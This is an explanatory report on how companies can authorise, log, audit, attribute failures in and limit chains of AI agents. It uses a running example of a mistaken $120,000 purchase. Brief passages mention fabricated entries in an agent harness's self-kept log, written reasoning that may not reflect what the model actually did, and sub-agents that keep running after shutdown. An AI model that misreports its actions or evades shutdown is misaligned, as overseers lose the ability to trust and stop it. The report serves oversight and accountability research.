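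AIP signs its tokens but does not encrypt them, so every company that verifies a chained token can read the earlier blocks. A seller that receives the retailer's token would learn that the retailer was willing to spend up to $15,000 on a $12,000 order, and might raise the price. The ordering agent could set a lower limit for the next handoff, but it could not hide the original.

An agent could use a new identifier for each task, which would make its activities harder to connect. But this would make it harder for a service to recognise an agent that had caused trouble before. Alternatively, a trusted party could hold the link between the identifier and the principal and reveal it only in a dispute. The service would then know that someone is answerable for the agent without knowing who, but the trusted party would hold a great deal of sensitive information.

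### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies have started to apply these ideas to purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to record what the buyer has authorised. If the buyer is present, the seller signs the contents and price of the cart, and then the buyer signs them too. If the buyer is absent, the agent relies on a mandate the buyer signed earlier, which sets conditions such as a maximum price. The card network and the bank can see from a separate payment mandate that an agent took part.

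Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, mainly helps sellers distinguish legitimate shopping agents from unwanted bots, whereas AP2 deals with what the buyer has approved. Under Visa's protocol, the agent identifies itself by signing its web requests with a key that the seller can check. Each signature is valid for a particular website for a short time, and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying.

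If an employee of the retailer had been present, AP2 would have required the checkout agent to get the employee's signature on a cart priced at $120,000, and the employee would probably have noticed the price. An advance mandate with a maximum of $15,000 would also have prevented the purchase, provided that the seller or payment company enforced it. Without a maximum, the mistaken purchase could have gone ahead, and the mandate would have been good evidence that the retailer had authorised it.

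Blackburn and colleagues add that an agent can produce a valid signature for a transaction that differs from the one a person approved. They propose tying the approval to a fingerprint of the exact transaction, including the recipient, amount and currency. Any change to these details would change the fingerprint and invalidate the approval. The fingerprint would catch the confusion between units and cases only if it also covered the unit of sale and the seller stated that unit correctly.

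### Where the standards stand

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a demonstration project to test how existing identity standards could work for agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. Its questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to link that action to a human's approval. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and in November NIST still described the project as planned.

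Some related work is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. But the February paper limits the initial project to agents within enterprises and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. NIST's first results may therefore help the retailer manage its own ordering agent, but not decide whether to trust agents from S and P that it finds on the open internet.

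The IETF has several drafts but no finished standard for delegation between agents at different companies. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens suit a single organisation and a few handoffs, but cannot adequately limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. Reece's document, dated August, describes the problem and sets requirements for a solution but does not define a protocol.

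*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is an individual draft on how to audit what agents delegate to one another. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July 2026, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). By November, the topic had a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which Flanagan describes alongside the discussions on OAuth and software identity.

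## What should be recorded, and who should be able to see it?

A signed delegation could prove that the retailer authorised Company P's checkout agent to buy, but it would not show why the agent bought ten times too much. Finding out would require a record of what the three agents sent each other. A full record would also contain the retailer's suppliers, prices and spending limit, so the companies have to decide how much to record and who may read it.

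### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposes three measures. An agent identifier indicates that an agent took part in an interaction, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or a tool provider can step in. An activity log records some of the agent's inputs and outputs. More informative versions of each measure also intrude more on users. The paper does not call for immediate adoption of these measures, but it suggests collecting more information where an agent's activity carries more risk.

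The least intrusive identifier shows only that some agent is involved. A more informative one links to a file on a specific agent, which might include its goal and its user. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier in the transactions to find the file and ask the deployer to investigate. To limit the loss of privacy, a designer can also restrict who sees the identifier. In a payment, for example, it might be visible only to the bank, or to both the bank and the seller.

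Monitoring can work without leaving a record. A filter can delete an abusive text message without anyone keeping a copy of the conversation. By 2024, some cloud companies offered business customers language models with abuse monitoring but no lasting logs, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Because monitoring requires immediate decisions, it works best with clear rules, such as spending caps, forbidden tools and bans on sending out sensitive data. A monitor that combines data from several agents is more intrusive, but it might, for instance, detect collusion from prices that move together across many sellers, even when no single seller's prices look suspicious.

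If each company had monitored only its own systems, they would probably have missed the retailer's problem. The retailer's monitoring would have shown the ordering agent sending a message to P, but not the payment. P's monitoring would have recorded a payment of $120,000, but not the $15,000 limit that made it wrong. P could still have flagged the payment for its size alone and held it until the retailer confirmed, as banks do with unusual transactions.

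A log can contain a brief summary, a sample of actions, only the important actions, or everything the agent received and produced. The deployer's log is more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent, while the tool provider's log is more useful for understanding the tool's own effects. Logs may also have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use. A hiring agent could treat one group of applicants unfairly for years before anyone noticed, and by then the company might have replaced it several times.

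### Agents on a user's own machine

All three measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent as a service, because the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through that company's systems. When someone runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer, no outside deployer sees everything it does. If the agent calls a model over the internet, the model's provider sees the model's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily what the agent then does with the user's files. If the model runs on the same computer, the only complete log is one that the user chooses to keep and can edit.

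*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that two other groups could help. Cloud companies can notice large deployments from their use of computing power, and could ask the customers running them to prove that they have visibility measures. Providers of websites and tools could refuse agents without an identifier, and a bank could accept only agents from deployers it trusts.

Both approaches have gaps. A cloud company cannot see an agent running on a home computer. A website can turn away an agent that announces itself, but an agent may instead click through the site as a person would. Websites could demand proof of a human identity for risky actions, but these checks would burden everyone and give the websites more personal data.

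### What a trace contains

Engineers can already reconstruct a task that passed through several programs by using a trace. A trace is a set of records, called spans, that each cover one piece of work, such as a search or a payment. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, from the documentation of an open-source project for monitoring software, explains that every span in a task carries the same trace number. Each span also has its own number, start and end times, and, except for the first span, the number of its parent, which is the span that led to it. Software can use this information to arrange spans from different computers into a tree.

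The trace number links the three companies' logs only if each request includes it and S's and P's software records it too.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for details such as an agent's identifier, its version and the model it uses. In April 2026, the fields for calling an agent did not include the principal or the permission behind the call, so companies that wanted to record these had to add their own fields. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions were still in development on 21 August and had no official release. Some products already use them, including Google Cloud's monitoring service.

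To reconstruct a handoff, an investigator needs to know:

- who sent the work, who received it, and who the principal was
- the instruction, the input that came with it, and the output that came back
- the permission that the receiver used
- the time and the software version, since a company may update an agent before anyone looks into a failure

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) propose a similar approach called decision–action lineage. It traces information from its source to the effects of an action, recording a minimum set of fields at each stage and an entry for every handoff.

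The retailer's purchase might produce the following trace. The first record covers the whole task, and the other two cover the handoffs to S and P.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace number | 7f3a | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| Parent | None | Record 1 | Record 1 |
| Sender | Retailer's employee | Ordering agent | Ordering agent |
| Receiver | Ordering agent | S's search agent | P's checkout agent |
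| Principal | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Instruction | Buy 1,000 units at about $12 each; spend at most $15,000 | Find an offer for this product | Buy 1,000 at $12 |
| Input | Product code | Product code | Offer from record 2 |
| Output | "Completed" | Price: $12 | "Completed"; total: $120,000 |
| Permission used | Purchases up to $15,000 | Search | Payment; no limit stated |
| Time | 10:00:00–10:00:50 | 10:00:05–10:00:12 | 10:00:15–10:00:48 |
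| Software version | Ordering agent 2.1 | Search agent 4.0 | Checkout agent 3.2 |

The trace shows one of the two mistakes. The limit appears in record 1 but not in record 3, so the ordering agent failed to pass it on. There is only a clue to the other mistake, the confusion over cases, because 1,000 × $12 is $12,000, a tenth of the total. Record 2 has no field for the unit of sale, so the trace doesn't show whether the checkout agent bought 1,000 cases, ordered 10,000 single units, or paid $120 for each unit. If the companies had required this field, record 2 would have contained either the answer or an obvious blank.

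To find out where the case size went missing, an investigator would need a fourth record showing what the search agent read in the seller's listing. Only S could supply that record.

By default, the trace would contain even less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Without those three rows, the trace would no longer show that anything had gone wrong. The status field would not show it either, because it only indicates whether an operation ended in an error, and this purchase went through. A company can instead store the content separately, under stricter access rules, and put only a reference to it in the trace.

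### What a hash chain can prove

After a $90,000 loss, a company might be tempted to alter its log. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. The fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ∥ r_i)

Here r_i is the ith record, h_(i−1) is the previous fingerprint, and ∥ means that the software joins the two before applying H. If someone edits the second record in a log of three, its fingerprint, h_2, no longer matches, and neither does h_3, because h_3 depends on h_2. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions and logs each decision. The system also numbers the records, so that a checker can distinguish a missing record from an edited one.

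Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by editing a record and recalculating every fingerprint after it. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges both weaknesses in the log of its own system, which screens AI-assisted genome design for biological risks. A company can fix both by regularly depositing the latest fingerprint and the number of records with an outsider. Any change to records made before the last deposit would then be detectable, although the company could still alter newer ones.

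A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when someone added it. If S's search agent recorded a price of $12 with no unit, the chain would preserve that incomplete record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a fingerprint can support a claim that a record existed and has not changed, but does not by itself establish who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the content is correct.

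A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a recorder that stores its fingerprints on a blockchain, and expressly states that completeness is not one of its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, which is unsurprising because a chain treats a false entry like any other. A separate log outside the harness detected all 28, but the experiment was small, and an outside log can catch only what passes through it.

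Independent records therefore matter more than a stronger seal on one company's log. If P's log omitted the purchase, the bank's record of a $120,000 payment would reveal the omission. Proving that an agent broke a rule is also easier than proving that it never did. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authenticated action and a complete list of the permissions granted can be enough to contradict a claim that an agent stayed within its permissions. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

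### Who needs to see what

Different people need different parts of these records. The retailer's employee, as the user, mainly needs to see the quantity, the unit and the total before the purchase becomes final. Company P, as a deployer, needs its own agent's inputs, outputs and versions in enough detail to find faults and notice abuse. P already receives this information by running the agent, so the main question is how much to keep. The seller, as the counterparty, needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, who answers for the order and whether the agent has permission to place it. It does not need to know the retailer's spending limit.

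An investigator needs the full content of one task, from every company involved, but only after something has gone wrong. A regulator more often wants information across many tasks, such as how often agents make large purchases and in which industries.

*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests adjusting how much detail a company provides and which records it shares. The company could provide totals only, records without names, or records with names. It could share all its records, only those that match an approved search, or specific records for which someone gives a compelling reason. Totals would be enough for many regulators, while an investigator could receive named records of a single purchase. Some regulators, however, routinely need names. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, collects the personal details of traders above a certain size so that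 it can combine their activity across brokers.

### The dispute over broad logging

The most serious objection to broad logging is that it could enable surveillance. As people hand more of their affairs to agents, agent logs increasingly record what those people do. These logs are also easier to collect than records of human activity, because so much agent activity passes through one deployer. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or deployers could abuse this access to monitor people without good reason.

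Businesses also want to protect trade secrets. If the retailer's log leaked, a competitor could learn what it buys, from whom and at what price. Model providers therefore offer business customers services that keep no logs, or that let customers delete them after a certain time. Data protection law limits logging too. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, logs may count as personal data if the agent had access to files that identify people. Other rules require companies to keep certain logs, so a company may have to comply with both sets of rules.

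Visibility requirements could also concentrate power. If banks and shops accepted agents only from certified deployers, people might have to use those deployers even if the companies logged far too much or their agents worked badly in some users' languages. Monitoring through cloud companies has a similar drawback, because a handful of them dominate the market and monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

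Defenders of logging can reply that companies don't have to show everyone everything they record. One option is selective disclosure. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events by default and allows disclosure of one event at a time, so the retailer could reveal its instruction to P without revealing its other suppliers. However, a company that chooses what to disclose may disclose only what suits it, so an investigator would need the power to demand the rest.

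A second option is to erase recorded content after a set time. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash chain covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself, so the company can erase the content and still prove that a decision was made and what it was. This protects long texts better than short ones. Anyone who had the fingerprint of a spending limit could test every whole-dollar amount until one matched, unless the software had mixed in a secret random value first. Time limits also make it harder to investigate harms that emerge slowly, such as bias in hiring.

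A third option is to lock the records until after an incident. Each company, or a trustee acting for its users, would hold them and release them only if an independent adjudicator agreed that someone had a compelling need. This would address much of the concern about routine surveillance, but the records could still be stolen, or the rules could later change. Companies would still have to collect the data in advance, because nobody knows which purchase will go wrong.

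These options do little about the power of large deployers. To address that, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests voluntary standards and free, open-source identifiers for people who run their own agents. This would follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. The paper also suggests requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, and giving business uses priority over personal ones.

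The distinction between business and personal uses seems right. Detailed records with restricted access are easy to justify in the retailer's case, because the amounts are large, the parties are companies and the sensitive content is mostly prices. They are much harder to justify for an agent that reads someone's messages or books their medical appointments. It may be better to monitor such an agent without storing anything, or to log only payments and other actions with serious consequences.

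### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about the safety of their agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 major agent products as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product, such as test results and protections against harmful actions, and found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

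Users could see detailed traces, including the model's written reasoning, in 10 of the 30 products. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed records of tool use. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not determine from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

Outsiders had even less information. Twenty-one products had no documented practice of telling users or other parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Only seven published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and six made their traffic look like that of an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. One product, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

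These figures describe only what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and a company with no public documentation may still keep excellent logs. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some products have probably changed since then. The index is good evidence that customers would have trouble comparing the safety of different agents, but it cannot show whether the retailer could obtain the logs it needs from S and P.

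### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can suggest why an agent acted as it did, which no other field records. If the checkout agent's log included the line "The seller supplies cases, so order 1,000 cases," an investigator would immediately have a plausible account of how the confusion arose.

The account might still be wrong, because written reasoning is another output of the model, not a direct record of the computation that produced the action. A detail in the input can influence the action without appearing in the reasoning, and the model can produce a sensible justification for something it would have done anyway. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the text could become even less informative. A product that keeps only a summary could also omit something important. Better traces would not remove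 the problem. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions can describe an agent's steps but do not expose the model's private reasoning.

An investigator can use the written reasoning as a lead and test it. For instance, they could run the checkout agent several times on the original offer, and several times on the same offer with the unit of sale and case size added. If it usually ordered 1,000 cases from the original offer and 100 from the more detailed one, the missing information probably caused the error, whatever reasoning the agent wrote at the time.

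## Can the agent that caused a failure be found from the records?

Even if the retailer, S and P all handed over complete logs, someone would still have to work out from them which action caused the $90,000 loss. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it went wrong. Traces are long, so much of the research tests whether a language model can read them instead. Recent models usually name the right agent, but they miss the right step about half the time on short traces and more often on long ones. Running the task again with one action changed gives better evidence, though it often points to several causes.

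### What counts as the decisive step

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore define the decisive error by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it alone, and call the new run τ′. The error is decisive if

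Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

The answer can depend on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are then correct too, whereas *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the system continue on its own. Suppose P's checkout agent would have ordered 1,000 cases even if S's search agent had reported the case size. The search agent's omission would be decisive under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, but not under *ReCast*'s method.

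Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for TraceElephant, their benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, they attribute the failure to the step at which that agent misses it, because the system could still have recovered until then. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier lets it through two steps later, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

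In the retailer's purchase, the earliest-error rule points to company S because the search agent's incomplete offer came first. Chen and colleagues' rule points to P if P's agent was supposed to confirm the unit of sale before paying, or to the retailer if the retailer's agent was supposed to check the offer. Any of the three companies could therefore be held responsible even if they all agree on the facts.

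A model can also look worse than it is when it defines the point of failure differently from the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the labels for one set of airline tasks place an omission at the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end of the run. GPT-4o, an older model, tended to look for an early root cause instead, and matched the label in only 6 of the 32 longer traces. Telling another model which convention the labels followed roughly doubled its accuracy, but it still did worse than a rule that always names the last step.

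### What models find in the logs

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion. The researchers gave language models each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving it and asking which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

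Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. For TraceElephant, they recorded 220 failures from three systems, along with each agent's inputs, tool results, and metadata such as the agents' instructions and the system's design. An AI agent that could search these full records identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and metadata, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. The inputs mattered most for finding the step, since removing them alone reduced that figure to 19%.

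In those tests, the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy on the full traces was 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The retailer's case resembles the tests with the answer, because everyone knows what the order should have been. But the retailer can see only what S's and P's agents sent back, not what they read or what instructions their operators gave them, so its position is closer to the 17% condition than to the 30% one.

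Chen and colleagues also let the judging agent rerun the system from a step it had flagged as a possible cause of the failure. This raised step accuracy to 33.3% and agent accuracy to 66.7%. The gain is small, perhaps because a rerun can only test steps the judging agent has already flagged.

Newer models do better, especially on short traces. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on Who&When, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter traces, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which averaged 29. Across both groups, they named the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 picked the labelled step in 45% to 50% of cases over repeated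 runs on 126 of the shorter failures.

Models may also encode more information about a failure than they give in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short traces, while the best method of asking the model directly found it in 14.3%. However, the classifier learned from labelled failures, so it may partly have picked up regularities in the labels.

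A developer who wants to repair a system needs to know which step caused the failure. In a dispute between companies that each ran one agent, identifying the agent is nearly enough to identify the company, and models are better at identifying the agent than the step.

### Why artificial failures are easier to trace

Scores are much higher on failures that researchers created on purpose. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to pick the record in a trace whose words and letter patterns most resembled those of the errors in its training data. It found the exact step in 90.86% of 6,257 failures from Who&When Pro, a benchmark of injected errors, but in only 27.06% of 218 natural failures from TraceElephant.

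One reason for the gap is that the injected failures in Who&When Pro have about 6 records each, while the natural ones in TraceElephant have about 27. A random guess is therefore right 29% of the time in Who&When Pro and 9% of the time in TraceElephant. The position of the error makes the injected failures even easier to guess, since always naming the last step is right for 49.38% of them but only 2.29% of the natural ones.

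Injection also leaves marks in the text. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain that the Who&When Pro benchmark was built by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. They trained a classifier to read the reasoning at each step separately, so it could not detect contradictions between steps. It still found the error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. Similarly, RecordRoute remained 86.75% accurate after Duan and colleagues masked the words that carried the content.

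In one of the two systems, the written reasoning stopped right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

Some of RecordRoute's gap probably arises because Duan and colleagues trained it separately for each benchmark, and TraceElephant offers far fewer training examples. The systems and tasks also differ. But when they tested it on injected failures from agent frameworks it had not seen in training, accuracy fell to 49.03%, about the same as always naming the last step. A high score on one company's test failures is therefore weak evidence of how the same tool would perform on a real purchase through three companies' agents.

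General-purpose models may not share this weakness. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The injected and natural errors mostly came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference.

### When experts disagree

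*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that low scores are due more to the benchmarks than to the models. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. The researchers did not tell them what a correct strategy would look like, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first while another accepts starting with code, so the two will find the mistake in different places. When the researchers sampled several answers from each model, the answers and reasons matched the range of expert views well.

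This is a good objection to scoring against one right answer. If two experts have sound reasons for choosing different steps, a model that agrees with one of them gets no credit under the other's label. But how much annotators disagree depends on their instructions. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a rule for assigning responsibility, and before any discussion their agreement scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rule narrows the range of answers by specifying in advance who was supposed to catch which errors, and companies could specify the same thing in a contract.

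Several plausible answers are useful to an engineer, who can fix more than one thing, but less useful to a court that has to decide whether S pays. Expert disagreement cannot fully explain the models' errors, because the models also do badly when researchers replace the experts' labels with an experiment.

### Changing one action and running the task again

In a counterfactual test, the investigator restores the system to its state just before a chosen step, changes one action, lets the agents continue, and records whether they now succeed. Because a model's output varies, the investigator has to repeat the run several times with the change and several times without it, then compare:

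effect of the change = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran this test in a simulation of an online retailer's back office. They asked 13 models to read 62 failed runs and propose one replacement action for each, then ran each modified version five times. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. Runs restarted from a random step with nothing changed succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without this comparison an investigator could mistake a chance success for a repair.

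In one of these runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it, but the email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and four or five of five reruns then succeeded, compared with one of five without the change. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the successes from none to three. Another changed a refund at step 42, and successes fell from three to none. Two repairs nine steps apart both helped, so a successful repair does not show that the investigator has found the original cause. *TrajAudit* (2026), which reports a similar test on coding agents, also treats success after a correction as support for a causal path, not as proof of a unique cause.

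Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how an agent's chance of success changes during a run. They restarted a coding agent from successive points in 47 failed runs, using about 331 reruns for each. If V_t is the chance of success after step t, the drop at that step is

Δ_t = V_(t−1) − V_t,

and the step with the largest drop is the decisive one. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance drained away over several steps. The decisive step usually came early and looked unremarkable. In 35 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code.

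Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same failed runs and looked for the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. Requiring an exact match is somewhat unfair, because in simulations even the full set of reruns recovered the exact step only 28% of the time. A more telling result is that the chance of success did not fall at about two thirds of the steps the models named. The runs involved single agents working on code, so the proportions may differ for several agents working together.

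A rerun's reliability also depends on how accurately the original state is restored. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only about three quarters of the runs they tried. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show how a faulty replay can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state from an identical copy. The restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time.

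The saved copies omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Restored copies of the same state agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. Saving the position as well removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result, and the experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, so it does not show that faulty replays lead to wrong verdicts. But it supports Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposal that anyone who attributes a failure to an earlier event should replay the run with that event changed, and report how closely an unedited replay matches the original.

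To replay the retailer's purchase, an investigator would need the seller's listing as it stood that day, the same versions of all three companies' agents, and a simulated payment service. If a provider had since changed or withdrawn one of the models, an exact replay might be impossible. The investigator could still measure how often a similar version makes the same mistake, but that would be weaker evidence about the original purchase.

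### Three changes that each prevent the loss

A counterfactual test of the purchase could change any of three actions.

| Action changed | Likely result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The search agent reports that the product comes only in cases of ten | The retailer gets 1,000 units for $12,000 | The ordering agent converts the quantity and requests 100 cases |
| The ordering agent passes on the $15,000 limit | The $120,000 payment does not go through | The checkout agent or payment service enforces the limit |
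| The checkout agent asks whether "1,000" means units or cases | The retailer gets 1,000 units for $12,000 | Someone who knows the answer replies before the purchase |

If the assumptions hold, each change prevents the $90,000 loss, so the test identifies three causes. The result also depends on what the investigator counts as success. Relaying the limit would have saved the money, but it might have left the retailer with no goods. The missing limit is therefore a cause of the loss, but not clearly a cause of the failure to place the right order.

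Testing one action at a time can miss a cause as well. Suppose P's agent had also treated every quantity as a number of cases, whatever the offer said. Adding the case size to the offer would not have corrected the order, and neither would removing P's faulty default, because the offer would still have lacked the case size. Only changing both would reveal their effect. Testing every combination of three suspected actions would take 256 reruns (2³ = 8 combinations at 32 reruns each), and ten actions would take 32,768 (1,024 combinations).

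One could divide responsibility in proportion to the drops that Shen and colleagues measure. Suppose the chance of avoiding the loss starts at 90%. It falls only to 80% when the search agent omits the case size, because the limit would probably still catch the error. It then falls to 20% when the ordering agent omits the limit, and to zero when the checkout agent buys. The search agent's share of responsibility would be 10/90, or 11%, the ordering agent's 67% and the checkout agent's 22%.

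Suppose the ordering agent had briefed P's agent before it received the offer, so that the limit went missing first. The chance of a good outcome might fall from 90% to 85%, then to 20% when the case size goes missing, and then to zero. The ordering agent's share drops to 6% and the search agent's rises to 72%, although both made the same mistakes as before. These shares show when the chance of a good outcome disappeared, which is a separate question from how the law divides a loss.

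### What the evidence could prove in a dispute

Without any attribution method, authentic logs could prove some facts, such as that the ordering agent did not pass on the limit. With S's record of the listing, they could also show where the case size was lost.

A model's reading of the logs would be much weaker evidence. Even the best result on Who&When is only 82% accuracy in naming the agent, and in those tests the model had a single log covering every agent. An investigator could use such a reading to decide where to look first, but it would be unwise to make S or P pay because a model had named its agent.

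A well-run replay could prove more. If adding the case size to the offer nearly always stopped P's agent from buying 1,000 cases, S would struggle to argue that the omission made no difference. The result would not show that S was the only cause, or that S had promised to report the case size.

S could respond, just as honestly, with a replay in which restoring the spending limit also prevented the loss. To keep each company from picking only the replays that favor it, the companies or the adjudicator would have to decide beforehand which actions to change and what counts as a good outcome. They would still need a contract or a legal rule to determine which company should have caught the mistake.

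## How can agents be limited, interrupted and shut down?

In the trace of the retailer's purchase, the ordering agent hands the job to Company P's checkout agent at 10:00:15, and the purchase goes through by 10:00:48. Anyone trying to intervene had 33 seconds to notice the mistake, find out which agent had the job and stop it. A limit set in advance does not depend on anyone reacting that quickly, but someone has to foresee what it should forbid. Intervening during a run can deal with problems nobody foresaw, if the stop command reaches every agent still working before that agent acts.

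### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, but those depend partly on how the agent does the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other fetches a larger set of data and sends it to an outside service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the first would produce the report without them. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest looking for a plan that fits within the existing permissions before asking for more.

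A permission should also end when the agent no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that needs an extra file for one part of its task. A system called PORTICO grants access for that part only and withdraws it once the tests pass. PORTICO blocked all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after the relevant part had ended, while a comparison system that granted the same permissions but did not withdraw them allowed all 10. Both systems completed the tasks equally well. The sample is small, but it suggests that permissions can be withdrawn early without reducing task completion. In the retailer's case, the search agent never needs permission to pay, and the checkout agent needs it for one purchase.

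### Spending and rate caps

A spending cap limits the total cost, and a rate cap limits how many actions an agent can take in a given time. A rate cap would not have stopped a single $120,000 order. If the checkout agent split the order into eight purchases, though, a limit of one every ten minutes would spread them over 70 minutes and give someone time to notice. Reid and colleagues also recommend ceilings on the number of sub-agents running at once and on the resources they use. These ceilings limit the damage if some sub-agents keep running after a shutdown.

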